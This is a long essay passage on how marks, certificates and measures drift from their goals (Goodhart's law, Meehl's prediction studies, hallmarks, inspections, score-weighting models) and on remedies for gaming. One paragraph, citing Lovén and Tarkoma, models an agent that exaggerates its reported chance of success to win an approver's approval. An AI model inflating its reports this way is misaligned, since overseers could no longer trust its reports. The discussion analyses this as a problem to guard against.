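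His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship. Applicants had to live in the United States for five years without a break, presumably to show their attachment to the country. Balchen had interrupted his residence to join Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica, where he flew the admiral over the South Pole. The naturalisation office ruled that he didn't qualify, because it couldn't assume that the expedition's base was American soil. An official who remembered the purpose of the rule might have counted the expedition in Balchen's favour.

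But the official may have remembered and had no power to make an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, develops this possibility in *Lost Purposes* (2007). Someone who wants chocolate has to open the car door to drive to the supermarket. If the shop has no chocolate, that person doesn't stand in the car park opening and closing the door, because one mind can keep track of why each step matters. An organisation may pay one person to open car doors, because somebody can count that, and that person has no reason to care whether anyone reaches the shop.

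Yudkowsky's main example is American schooling. Politicians need to show voters progress this year, so officials look for something they can measure this year. Publishers know that committees compare textbooks by how many subjects they cover, so they pack in more than any class can finish. The children who have to use the books can't vote or sit on the committees. Yudkowsky cites a survey in the San Francisco area in which 80% of primary-school teachers spent less than an hour a week on science, and blames compulsory tests in other subjects. The survey shows how little science a school can teach while meeting its targets, but without figures from before the tests, it can't show that the tests were the cause.

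Each extra person who handles a decision adds a chance that its purpose will be forgotten. If six people handle a decision in turn, and each remembers the purpose nine times out of ten, all six will remember it only about 53% of the time, assuming their lapses are unrelated. If they all answer to the same measure, they may all forget the purpose together.

Yudkowsky says that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves, which seems to conflict with the Fitbit owners who forgot about their health. The difference may be how soon people learn that a plan has failed. A shopper who finds an empty shelf knows at once, but someone who counts steps may take years to notice that the habit has stopped making life better. Ordinary language also makes it easy to confuse a goal with the means to it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, points out that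 people use "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her the penicillin that might do it. But the claim about one's own plans does fit the finding that managers surrogate less when they have helped to select the strategy.

In a long chain of requirements, the substitution can persist without anyone making a mistake or changing their values. Yudkowsky describes a student who works hard at a pointless course because the university requires it for a bachelor's degree. The student needs that degree to take a master's, and the master's to get a well-paid job. The lecturer is paid to teach the course, and the employer has no quicker way to sort applications. All three may know the course is useless, but the student can't get the degree without it, and the employer, who might prefer a different course, doesn't set the syllabus.

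## When following the mark is the right thing to do

An employer with 400 applicants for one job may know that a degree includes useless courses and still be right to sort by it. The case against relying on marks can make this look like laziness. As an argument, it runs:

1. A mark leaves out part of the goal.
2. Someone who examines the case directly can judge the goal better than the mark does.
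3. Examining the case costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. So a relying party should look past the mark and examine the case.

Sometimes all three premises are true. A collector about to spend £5,000 on an early spoon can examine its wear in ten minutes, and wear is good evidence of age. But for many marks, at least one premise is false.

### Fixed rules and expert judgement

A fixed rule can judge a case better than an expert who studies it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl tested this for predictions, such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. An expert can read the file and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few facts from the file into a formula. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl reviewed twenty studies in which the formulas consistently did better than skilled people. Many clinical psychologists refused to believe this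 result.

Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two were about equally accurate. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later count, in which experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental-health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most stringent set of studies.

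People are good at gathering facts but less good at combining them. A formula gives exam results the same weight every time, while an interviewer may give them great weight on Monday and hardly any on Tuesday, after meeting a charming candidate with poor results.

A statistical model's advantage over expert judgment can also be too small to matter. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared a model's forecasts with clinicians' forecasts of whether patients in treatment would stop injuring themselves. The model was right 67% of the time and the clinicians 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But giving the model the clinicians' forecasts didn't make it more accurate, and clinicians who felt more confident were no more accurate than the others.

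A certificate, like a crude formula, combines several facts into one verdict in the same way for everyone. An employer who ignores an applicant's grade and instead forms a general impression from the exam papers it was based on may therefore do worse than one who uses the grade.

But these studies don't show that certificates beat experts. Researchers usually build a formula from cases with known outcomes, whereas a certifier may choose a property to test without checking that it predicts the goal. LEED's energy points, for example, were a poor guide to a building's energy use. Factory managers also have more reason to deceive an auditor than most patients have to give false information about their health.

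Rare events are hard to predict by any method. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites reviews that found too little evidence to justify using suicide risk scales. Another review it cites found that prediction models classified people accurately overall but were almost useless for predicting a particular suicide. The same can happen when predicting factory fires. Suppose 10 of 10,000 factories will have a serious fire next year, and a rule flags 8 of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The rule is right about 95% of the factories, but only 8 of the roughly 508 it flags will have a fire. An expert would face the same difficulty, so this is a reason to distrust confident forecasts from both rules and experts.

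Experts have an advantage over a rule when they know something it doesn't cover. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A buyer who breathes on a hallmarked coffee pot and sees a seam around the marks has the same reason to ignore the hallmark.

People tend to see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a rule is right in 70% of ordinary cases and an expert in 60%. In 20 unusual cases, the rule is right twice and the expert 19 times, so the expert gains 17 correct answers by overruling it. But an expert who also overrules it in 200 ordinary cases loses 20 correct answers and does worse overall than if they had always followed the rule.

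### Why strangers prefer rules

An expert may judge better than the mark does, but other people have to trust the expert. The historian Theodore Porter argues that this need for trust explains much of the appeal of numbers. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he calls quantification "a technology of distance". Members of a small, close group can rely on one another's judgement, but a rule lets people far away check how someone reached a decision.

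Income tax is one of Porter's examples. Nobody has found a formula for what each person ought to pay. If a government asked people to contribute a fair share, many would plead hardship or point to the good they already do. Porter thinks wise officials, or "accountant-kings", might even do a better job of setting each person's bill than the rules do. But bills would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power. So countries use long tax codes, although accountants keep finding loopholes in them.

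The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted strict rules under similar pressure. A 1936 law allowed it to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to attack its figures. The Corps also fought the Bureau of Reclamation over which agency should build a dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached opposite answers. After the fight, which lasted more than a decade, the government pushed for uniform methods, at the expense of the agencies' freedom to judge for themselves.

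The cost of examining cases includes the cost of making the examiner trustworthy. Suppose an office handles 10,000 permit applications a year. Letting officials use their judgement instead of applying a rule would prevent 300 errors that cost £500 each, and the extra time would cost £100,000, for a net saving of £50,000. But if officials favoured friends or took bribes in 2% of cases, they would add 200 errors costing £100,000, and the office would be £50,000 worse off than with the rule.

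In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, the biologist David Haig describes this as a choice between two risks of corruption. Clear criteria make it easier for candidates to game the test, while vague ones make it easier for judges to be unfair. Haig sees both risks in university teaching. Weaker students want marking rules that tell them what earns a grade, and teachers want freedom to judge. But administrators rate teachers partly on students' evaluations, so a teacher with that freedom can trade good grades for good reviews.

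The New York teachers who raised exam scores just below the cutoff mostly seem to have meant well, but their help could be unfair because a pupil's chance of getting it depended heavily on the school.

Porter's history explains why people adopt rules, but that doesn't show the rules are good. Rules can also conceal judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standard figures often mislead and that investors needed a professional's interpretation. Regulators insisted on standard figures anyway, and Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. Someone who trusts a rule because no official can bend it should check whether officials can. In Gujarat, the legal limits on pollution were precise, but auditors still wrote down false readings.

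### Marks that confer a status

The claim that a mark leaves out part of the goal assumes that the mark indicates some quality. Some marks instead give a person or thing a status, such as being allowed to practise medicine or being money. The philosopher John Searle described the rules behind such marks as having the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, checkmate counts as a win, so it would make no sense to call it a rough proxy for winning.

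A banknote's paper has little value. The note is money because the central bank issued it and has not withdrawn it. When the Bank of England withdrew its paper £20 notes in 2022, their watermarks were still intact, but shops no longer had to treat them as money. A shopkeeper who accepts a valid note without thinking about the paper is not substituting the mark for the goal. She would be if she suspected a note was forged but accepted it because it passed the shop's detector and she could probably pass it on, since she would then be accepting the test result in place of genuine money.

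A passport gives permission to travel, but it is only evidence of nationality. Airline staff need to know whether a passenger has a valid travel document, so checking the passport is enough for them. A citizen whose passport expired last week is still a citizen, and an official who treated her as a foreigner because it had expired would be substituting the document for the status it is supposed to prove.

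The international chess federation awards the title of grandmaster for life to players who reach a certain rating and get strong enough results in tournaments. The organisers of a tournament that reserves places for grandmasters need to check only who has the title. A club looking for its strongest player should look at recent results, because an eighty-year-old grandmaster may no longer play at that level. A player who arranges results with opponents to get the title is pursuing it instead of the playing strength it is meant to recognise.

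Many marks, such as a medical licence, both give permission to practise and serve as evidence of competence. If an excellent surgeon forgets to renew her licence, she loses the permission but none of her skill. A hospital that stops her operating until she renews it is enforcing a rule about who may operate, and hasn't mistaken the licence for skill. It would be making that mistake if it gave a difficult operation to whichever surgeon was free, on the grounds that all of them had licences.

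The two jobs also explain why a relying party can accept a mark without looking further, while the licensing body can't. A pharmacist with a prescription may need to know only that the doctor is allowed to write it. The licensing body has to ask whether its requirements protect patients, because the licence exists to protect them.

### Is Goodhart's law a law?

Goodhart's law was about statistical relationships that a government tries to use for control. Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the popular version lost this point when "statistical regularity" became "measure". People sometimes quote the popular version to dismiss a mark. If every measure did stop being good once it became a target, nobody could safely rely on a mark that others wanted to get.

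Davies gives three examples of targets that remain good measures. A thermostat measures room temperature, which is also its target. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Many central banks now target inflation itself instead of the money supply, and although this approach has problems, it avoids the one Goodhart observed. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing people care about, not something that has merely correlated with it.

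This is good advice, though aiming at the right thing doesn't prevent cheating, as Davies acknowledges. Volkswagen cheated on a test that measured the very gases the regulator wanted to limit. A thermostat is reliable partly because nobody is usually trying to fool it. Office workers who feel cold and can't change its setting may put an ice pack on the sensor.

John and colleagues make a stronger claim than Goodhart did, but a weaker one than the popular version of Goodhart's law. The pressure they describe separates a proxy from its goal only if nothing counterbalances it. Suppose a sales department pays staff for each phone call they make, so staff keep their calls short and sales fall. If the losses are large enough, managers will change the scheme or the firm will go bankrupt. The market therefore limits how badly the proxy can fail. John and colleagues expect failure to last longer in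 institutions that face few such limits.

The people who use a mark can also discourage attempts to fix it. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. People may also keep a poor proxy because better information would cost more than it is worth.

Researchers can test for a pressure even if it shows only when nothing balances it. They can remove or add a safeguard and see whether the proxy changes, just as we can test for the pull on a book by taking away the table under it. The Gujarat experiment added safeguards, and false reports fell sharply.

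When the stakes rose on Brazil's university entrance exam, its scores became better at predicting who would graduate. This is harder for John and colleagues to explain. They could reply that preparing for the exam taught students useful things, so few ways of raising the score were unrelated to the goal. That may be right, but it is easy to find such a reason after seeing the result, and a real prediction would require naming it beforehand.

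In a published commentary, the economist Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors objected that many proxies are bad from the start, even without pressure to make them worse. For example, scientific publishers make profits of 20% to 40% partly because researchers write and review articles for them without pay. The publishers' profits are therefore a poor measure of what they do for science, even if no one has gamed them.

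John and colleagues accepted this and distinguished "open" failure, in which a proxy is poor for some outside reason, from "closed" failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Giving an exam more weight may still improve decisions if the exam covers too little but nobody can game it, but if pupils are learning tricks that work only in the exam, more weight will make it less informative.

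The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blamed the goals instead of the proxies. He argued that no measure can fully capture an abstract goal such as justice or safety, and that institutions can last for centuries by keeping up the illusion that they are achieving one. On this view, the French in Hanoi were attempting the impossible task of building a new France in Asia, and counting dead rats was only a small part of it. The authors replied that some goals deserve to be abandoned, but that a proxy can make an institution look legitimate and still help it approach a worthwhile goal. This seems right for most certificates. No inspection can capture everything that "safe" means, but one that finds locked fire exits can still save lives.

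The most serious objection is that whether a mark fails depends on who chooses the goal. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu observed that what is a failure for one system is a success for another. The biologist Peter Nonacs made a similar point about peacocks. If a peahen's goal is healthy chicks, a male's huge tail may mislead her. But if her goal is many grandchildren, the tail is an accurate guide, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates.

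John and colleagues replied that there is no single "correct" goal, and that failure always depends on whose goal one has in mind. That answers the objection but weakens the claim to have found a law, because someone who can choose the goal after seeing the result can call almost any proxy a success or a failure. John and colleagues still ask whether proxy failure might be "akin to a natural law", one that leaves traces even where no failure occurs. The evidence supports only a common tendency with known causes. Choosing the goal is usually less of a problem for certificates, because people can state it before they look at the results.

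When a mark has become a target, it makes sense to check whether someone could get it without serving the goal, and whether anyone would notice, because being a target isn't enough reason to ignore the mark.

### When a relying party may stop at the mark

A relying party who needs only a status can stop once it is clear that the mark is genuine and still valid. Someone who wants to know about a quality can reasonably stop if all of these are true:

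- The test covers the part of the goal that matters for this decision.
- A holder without the quality would find the mark hard to get or keep.
- Nothing known about this particular case suggests that the mark is wrong.
- A closer look would cost more than it is likely to save.

The likely saving is easy to estimate roughly:

saving = chance that the marked item is bad × chance that a closer look reveals it × loss avoided

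Suppose 1% of items with a certain mark are bad and a closer look would reveal half of the bad ones. For a £40 pair of headphones, a closer look saves an average of 20p, so the buyer should trust the mark. For a flat with a hidden fault that would cost £200,000, it saves an average of £1,000, so a £600 survey is worth paying for. The buyer should also count the loss from wrongly rejecting good items, which can be large if the buyer isn't an expert.

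Someone who looks no further than the mark for these reasons hasn't substituted it for the goal, as long as they would look again if they learned it had become unreliable. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy.

But if every buyer sensibly stops at the mark, it may become unreliable without anyone noticing. Suppose 10,000 people buy the same headphones, and any fault would be in the design and so shared by every pair. A £100 test of one pair, with the same chance of finding the fault, would save the buyers about £2,000 on average, or 20p each. No single buyer would pay £100 to save 20p, so someone else has to do the testing.

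## Ways to keep a mark tied to its goal

Few buyers will pay to test a marked product themselves, so a certifier or regulator has to keep the mark reliable. The right method depends on why marked products fail to meet the goal. Surprise inspections can expose a firm that cheats, but they can't fix a standard that requires safety manuals if the manuals don't prevent accidents.

### Surprise tests and penalties

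Repeating a test without warning is mainly a remedy for adversarial failure. Suppose a firm gains G if it gets away with a fake mark and loses F if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance that they catch it, faking pays on average when:

(1 − p)G > pF

With a gain of £10,000 and a penalty of £90,000, the expected gain equals the expected penalty when p is 0.1, so inspectors have to catch more than one fake in ten to deter faking. If a visit exposes only half of the fakes, they have to visit more than one firm in five.

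A bigger penalty can reduce the share of fakes inspectors need to catch, but only if firms have enough money to lose. With a penalty of £990,000, catching just over one fake in a hundred would be enough to deter faking. But a firm with only £40,000 can't lose more than that, so inspectors would still have to catch more than one in five such firms. A penalty also works only if people believe the threat. Many silversmiths moved hallmarks despite the £500 fine.

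Large penalties are also hard on honest firms when tests give wrong results. Suppose there are 1,000 honest firms and the test wrongly fails 1% of those inspected. If inspectors visit a tenth of the firms each year, about one honest firm a year is wrongly fined £90,000. If they visit one in a hundred and fine £990,000, this happens about once in ten years. The total cost is much the same, but the larger fine may bankrupt an honest firm. Officials who know this may hesitate to impose it.

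Lovén and Tarkoma prove a related limit for an agent that reports how likely its plan is to succeed. The approver can allow for exaggeration by requiring a higher reported chance, but only while the largest possible penalty exceeds the value of approval. Suppose again that the approver wants plans with at least a 60% chance of success, and that the penalty is the square of the exaggeration. An agent with a 60% plan loses 0.16 points by reporting 100%. If approval is worth 0.2 points, even an agent with a 56% plan gains by reporting 100%, so no threshold keeps out every plan below 60%. The approver has to make approval less valuable or increase the penalty for exaggeration.

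The best evidence for surprise checks comes from Gujarat, where false pollution reports fell by about 80%, although the way auditors were paid and appointed changed at the same time. Holders of a mark may respond to such checks by looking for tricks that the rules don't forbid, which a penalty for faking doesn't deter.

### Hidden and changing tests

If holders know the goal but not the measure, their best plan may be to serve the goal. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses measures that are secret, random or chosen after the event, all of which make gaming less rewarding.

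Suppose a course has ten topics, an exam has one question on each of four topics, and a pupil needs three right answers to pass. If the four topics are public, a pupil can learn only those and get full marks. If the exam board draws them at random and keeps the draw secret, a pupil who has learned only four topics has about a 12% chance of passing. But a pupil who has learned eight now has about a 13% chance of failing. The secret draw makes the exam harder to game, but it also makes results depend more on luck. The board could reduce this effect by asking more questions, which would take more of everyone's time.

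Secret measures also become known over time. Holders work out what the certifier measures by seeing who gets the mark, and managers whose results depend on the test may leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when the certifier uses them once and then replaces them, as exam boards do with their papers. The Goldsmiths' Company did something similar with the mark itself in 1739, when it changed the shape of its punches.

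A firm that fails a secret test may not know what to improve, and it can't easily show that the certifier treated it unfairly. Choosing the measure afterwards is even riskier, because the certifier can pick measures that favour its friends. Manheim suggests limiting that choice. The certifier could publish a full list of measures in advance and later decide only how much each counts, or leave the decision to an outsider or a lottery announced beforehand. For most certificates, it is probably enough to publish the standard and keep secret only the date of the visit and which items the inspector will sample.

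### Several measures in place of one

A school rating based half on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science or art. Manheim argues that even a crude extra measure, such as hours spent in art classes, would give schools a reason to keep teaching art. Extra measures therefore help most when effort has moved to what the test covers. They may also help people remember the goal, since Choi and colleagues found less surrogation among managers whose pay depended on several measures.

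Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, recommend this approach for judging how well farm animals live. Animal welfare science began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists distrusted talk of animals' feelings. Researchers who wanted a respectable discipline chose things they could measure objectively, such as heart rate and the level of stress hormones in blood or faeces. These measures suited the definition of welfare at the time, how well an animal coped with its surroundings. But an animal with little stress may still have little to enjoy, and Browning and Veit say the emphasis on stress is partly why researchers overlooked positive experiences for so long.

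They propose a few carefully chosen measures, each directly linked to a different aspect of welfare, which is a sensible solution when a measure covers too little. Their claim that incentives made stress markers a *worse* guide to welfare is harder to accept on the evidence they give. They cite many studies that recommend changes based on hormone levels without discussing what those levels mean. This suggests that researchers accepted the proxy too readily, but the link between stress and welfare could have been just as strong as before.

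Good extra measures can be hard to find. The Scottish Government includes parasites, pneumonia in pigs and injuries in a list of welfare indicators, and acknowledges that the indicators tend to cover health and negative signs. The Food Ethics Council notes that people may use a cage-free system as a proxy for dustbathing and foraging, because nobody has yet established a practical way to measure those behaviours. A crowded barn could satisfy that proxy even if its hens can do little of either.

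Requiring a farm to pass every test makes the mark stronger evidence but harder for good farms to get. Suppose a good farm has a 95% chance of passing each of five tests and a bad farm has a 50% chance. If the results are independent, 77% of good farms pass all five, compared with 3% of bad ones, so nearly a quarter of good farms miss out. The certifier could average the scores instead, but then a farm could offset poor hen welfare with excellent paperwork.

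Adding measures gives the certifier more to protect from cheating, and it doesn't help if one trick works on all of them. A farmer who moves sick birds elsewhere before the inspector arrives may improve the figures for injuries, parasites and deaths at once. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects takes up more teaching time and doesn't help if pupils cheat in all of them.

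### Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

A mark can be right on the day of the test and wrong later. Suppose all certified firms are good at first, but 10% of those still good slip each year. After five years, only 59% are still good. If the certifier retests every firm each year and withdraws the mark from those that have slipped, the share of certified firms that are good never falls below 90%. But even firms that stay good then have to take five tests in five years.

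How often a certifier retests should depend on how quickly the quality can change. The purity of a silver spoon is the same a century later unless someone alters the spoon, so a hallmark needs no expiry date. A restaurant kitchen can become filthy in a week, so its mark needs regular renewal. Because an owner who knows the renewal date can clean just before it, renewal works better with some surprise visits in between.

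An expiry date spares the certifier from having to accuse anyone, because a firm that does nothing loses the mark. Withdrawing a mark early requires evidence and usually loses the certifier a client, which may help explain why TRUSTe revoked only two privacy seals in its first ten years. A firm can also keep displaying a withdrawn certificate, so buyers need a public register to check.

The standard can also go out of date. Manheim recommends setting dates in advance to review a measure, because even a good one tends to go wrong as people's behaviour changes. A certifier could let its standard expire unless it can show the standard still predicts what buyers care about.

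### Checking marks against later outcomes

The most direct way to check whether a mark still tracks its goal is to follow its holders. A certifier of factory safety could compare accidents at certified factories over the next three years with accidents at similar factories that failed or never applied. If the certified factories have just as many accidents, more honest auditing won't help, and the certifier needs to test something else. This comparison can reveal causal and extremal failures that a perfectly accurate test would miss.

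The main drawback is delay. Manheim describes a report on self-driving cars that distinguishes leading measures, which are available early, from lagging ones, which may come too late but can be more precise and more closely tied to the goal. For example, a car's sudden stops might be a leading measure and its crashes a lagging one. A certifier can use leading measures to make decisions and lagging ones to check whether those decisions were good.

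Publishing the outcomes lets outsiders do the checking, as Scofield did once New York released its buildings' energy use. But a holder whose reputation depends on the results has a reason to choose easier cases. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) mentions hospitals that admit healthier patients to improve their scorecards, and law schools that hire their own graduates to rise in the rankings.

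Averages can also be unfair to organisations that take on harder cases. Suppose state A's schools average 80 points with richer pupils and 60 with poorer ones, while state B's average 78 and 58. A scores higher with both groups. But if half of A's pupils are poorer and only a tenth of B's are, A averages 70 overall and B 76. Manheim cites an analysis of American education rankings that found such reversals. Publishing results for each group is therefore better.

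A check intended to find problems can become another target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a phonics test for six-year-olds in Britain. Researchers found the test useful for identifying children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. A certifier can reduce this danger by using outcomes to correct its test, but not to reward or punish individual holders of the mark.

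### Giving a gamed score less weight

Another remedy is to use the same score but let less depend on it. Frankel and Kartik asked how much weight a decision-maker should give a score that people can game. In the notation used earlier, each person has a natural score η and a gaming ability γ. If w is the weight that the decision gives to the score, the score is:

x = η + wγ

Suppose a university wants to base its scholarships on η but can see only x. If η and γ are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error is:

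(1 − w)² + w⁴

This assumes the university corrects for the average amount of gaming. The first term is the error from paying too little attention to real differences between students, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| How the university sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| It assumes nobody will game the score | 1 | 1.00 |
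| It keeps adjusting the weight to fit new data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Data from before the scholarships existed suggest a weight of 1. Once the university uses that weight, students game the score, and new data suggest a weight of only 0.5. If the university switches to 0.5, students game the score less, and the data suggest 0.8. After more adjustments, the university settles on 0.68, where the weight it uses matches the weight the data suggest.

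A weight slightly below 0.68 is better. At 0.68 the university is making the best use of the scores it has, so a small cut makes that use only slightly worse. The cut also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. The best weight is 0.59, with an error about 9% lower.

The university then has to keep its promise to give the scores a weight of only 0.59. At that weight the scores are so informative that the weight that best fits the data is 0.74. If students expect the university to raise the weight, they will game the scores as before. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that gives credit scores less weight than its rivals will make worse lending decisions than they do, while borrowers keep gaming the scores for the other banks. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could be a reason for government intervention.

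The advice to give a score less weight also assumes that gaming is useless. If the university values the ability to prepare for a test, as may be the case in Brazil, giving the score more weight can be the best policy. Giving a yes-or-no mark less weight means giving its holders a smaller advantage.

Ball extended the idea to scores that combine several measures. Suppose a certifier grades restaurants on samples taken from their worktops and on staff training records. Both are equally accurate when nothing is at stake, but restaurants' ability to dress up the records varies twice as much as their ability to influence the samples. In a case from Ball's paper with these proportions, the weights work out roughly as follows:

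| | Samples | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games either measure | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Customers see both results and weigh them | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| The certifier publishes only the best combined score | 0.35 | 0.27 |

To discourage gaming, the combined score gives the records less weight than they deserve and the samples more, so that the total is still right on average. Customers who could see both results would want to shift some weight back to the records, which would give restaurants more reason to make the records look better. Publishing only the total prevents this, but in this example it reduces the average squared error by less than 0.2%, so a certifier might reasonably prefer to publish the separate results.

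The gain can be larger when measures differ more. Ball reports a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation did better than one that ignored it.

### The treadmill

When holders learn to beat a test and the certifier makes it harder, the holders have a new test to beat. John and colleagues call this cycle the "proxy treadmill", a term from the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig, who found an example in pregnancy. Mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers evolved to require more, and embryos now produce huge amounts. The embryos' version also evolved to last longer in the blood.

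When a certifier adds requirements to catch dishonest firms, honest firms have to meet them too. Suppose 900 honest firms and 100 dishonest ones hold a mark, and the certifier introduces paperwork that costs each firm £500 a year. If this stops 40 of the dishonest firms, each of which would have cost its customers £5,000, it saves customers £200,000 but costs firms £500,000. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. If good small firms give up the mark, lacking it becomes weaker evidence that a firm is bad.

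A better fix burdens dishonest firms more than honest ones, which is Spence's condition again. An unannounced kitchen inspection takes perhaps an hour of the manager's time at a clean restaurant, but it is a much greater burden on a dirty one.

Manheim suggests looking for likely tricks before a measure comes into use, which takes less effort than dealing with them afterwards. But a certifier that blocks every trick with a new rule can make good work harder. For example, if a school pays teachers only for hours in the classroom, they may neglect lesson planning. The school could also require a fixed number of planning hours, but then a teacher who would have learned more from watching a colleague can't spend those hours doing so.

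Browning and Veit think the treadmill can end, and they expect a few measures directly linked to welfare to end it. John and colleagues likewise accept that some proxies can't be inflated because they are causally linked to the goal. Neither paper tests whether a set of certification measures has this property. Researchers could test this on farms by comparing certified scores with independent assessments of the same animals over several years. If the scores rose while the assessments stayed the same, the farmers would have found a way to score better on the new measures without improving welfare.

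### When to abolish a mark

A mark is worth abolishing when it costs more than it saves and nobody can repair it cheaply. In the earlier example of a trade where bad firms learned to pass, 750 firms hold the mark and 60% of them are good, compared with half of all firms. If each holder spends £2,000 a year on the mark, the total cost is £1.5 million. If customers make 40,000 purchases a year, choosing marked firms rather than choosing at random spares them 4,000 bad purchases. At a loss of £300 per bad purchase, that saves £1.2 million, which is less than the mark costs. With 60,000 purchases, the mark would save £1.8 million and be worth keeping.

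This comparison assumes that customers would choose at random without the mark. The mark is worth less if they have good reviews to go by. But even a poor certificate may be worth keeping if employers would start judging applicants by their accents without it.

Removing the reward while keeping the measurement may be enough. Manheim suggests that a company could use performance figures to find skilled workers who can help struggling colleagues, rather than to set bonuses. This approach is most attractive where people already care about the work. Manheim cites research on civil services, including Nigeria's, that found staff autonomy more effective than close monitoring.

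The monarch's head, a stamp on British silver which showed that duty had been paid, disappeared because Parliament abolished the tax in 1890. Buyers lost little protection, because the lion mark still showed that the silver was sterling, though forgers went on faking old marks for collectors.

That was an easy case because the tax had gone too. In Hanoi, officials still wanted fewer rats when they stopped paying for tails, and people who had bred rats for the reward released them into the city. Before ending a reward, officials can ask what people have built up to earn it and what they will do with it afterwards. A government that is unsure about abolishing a certificate could first drop it in a few randomly chosen districts, then compare complaints, prices and accidents with those elsewhere.
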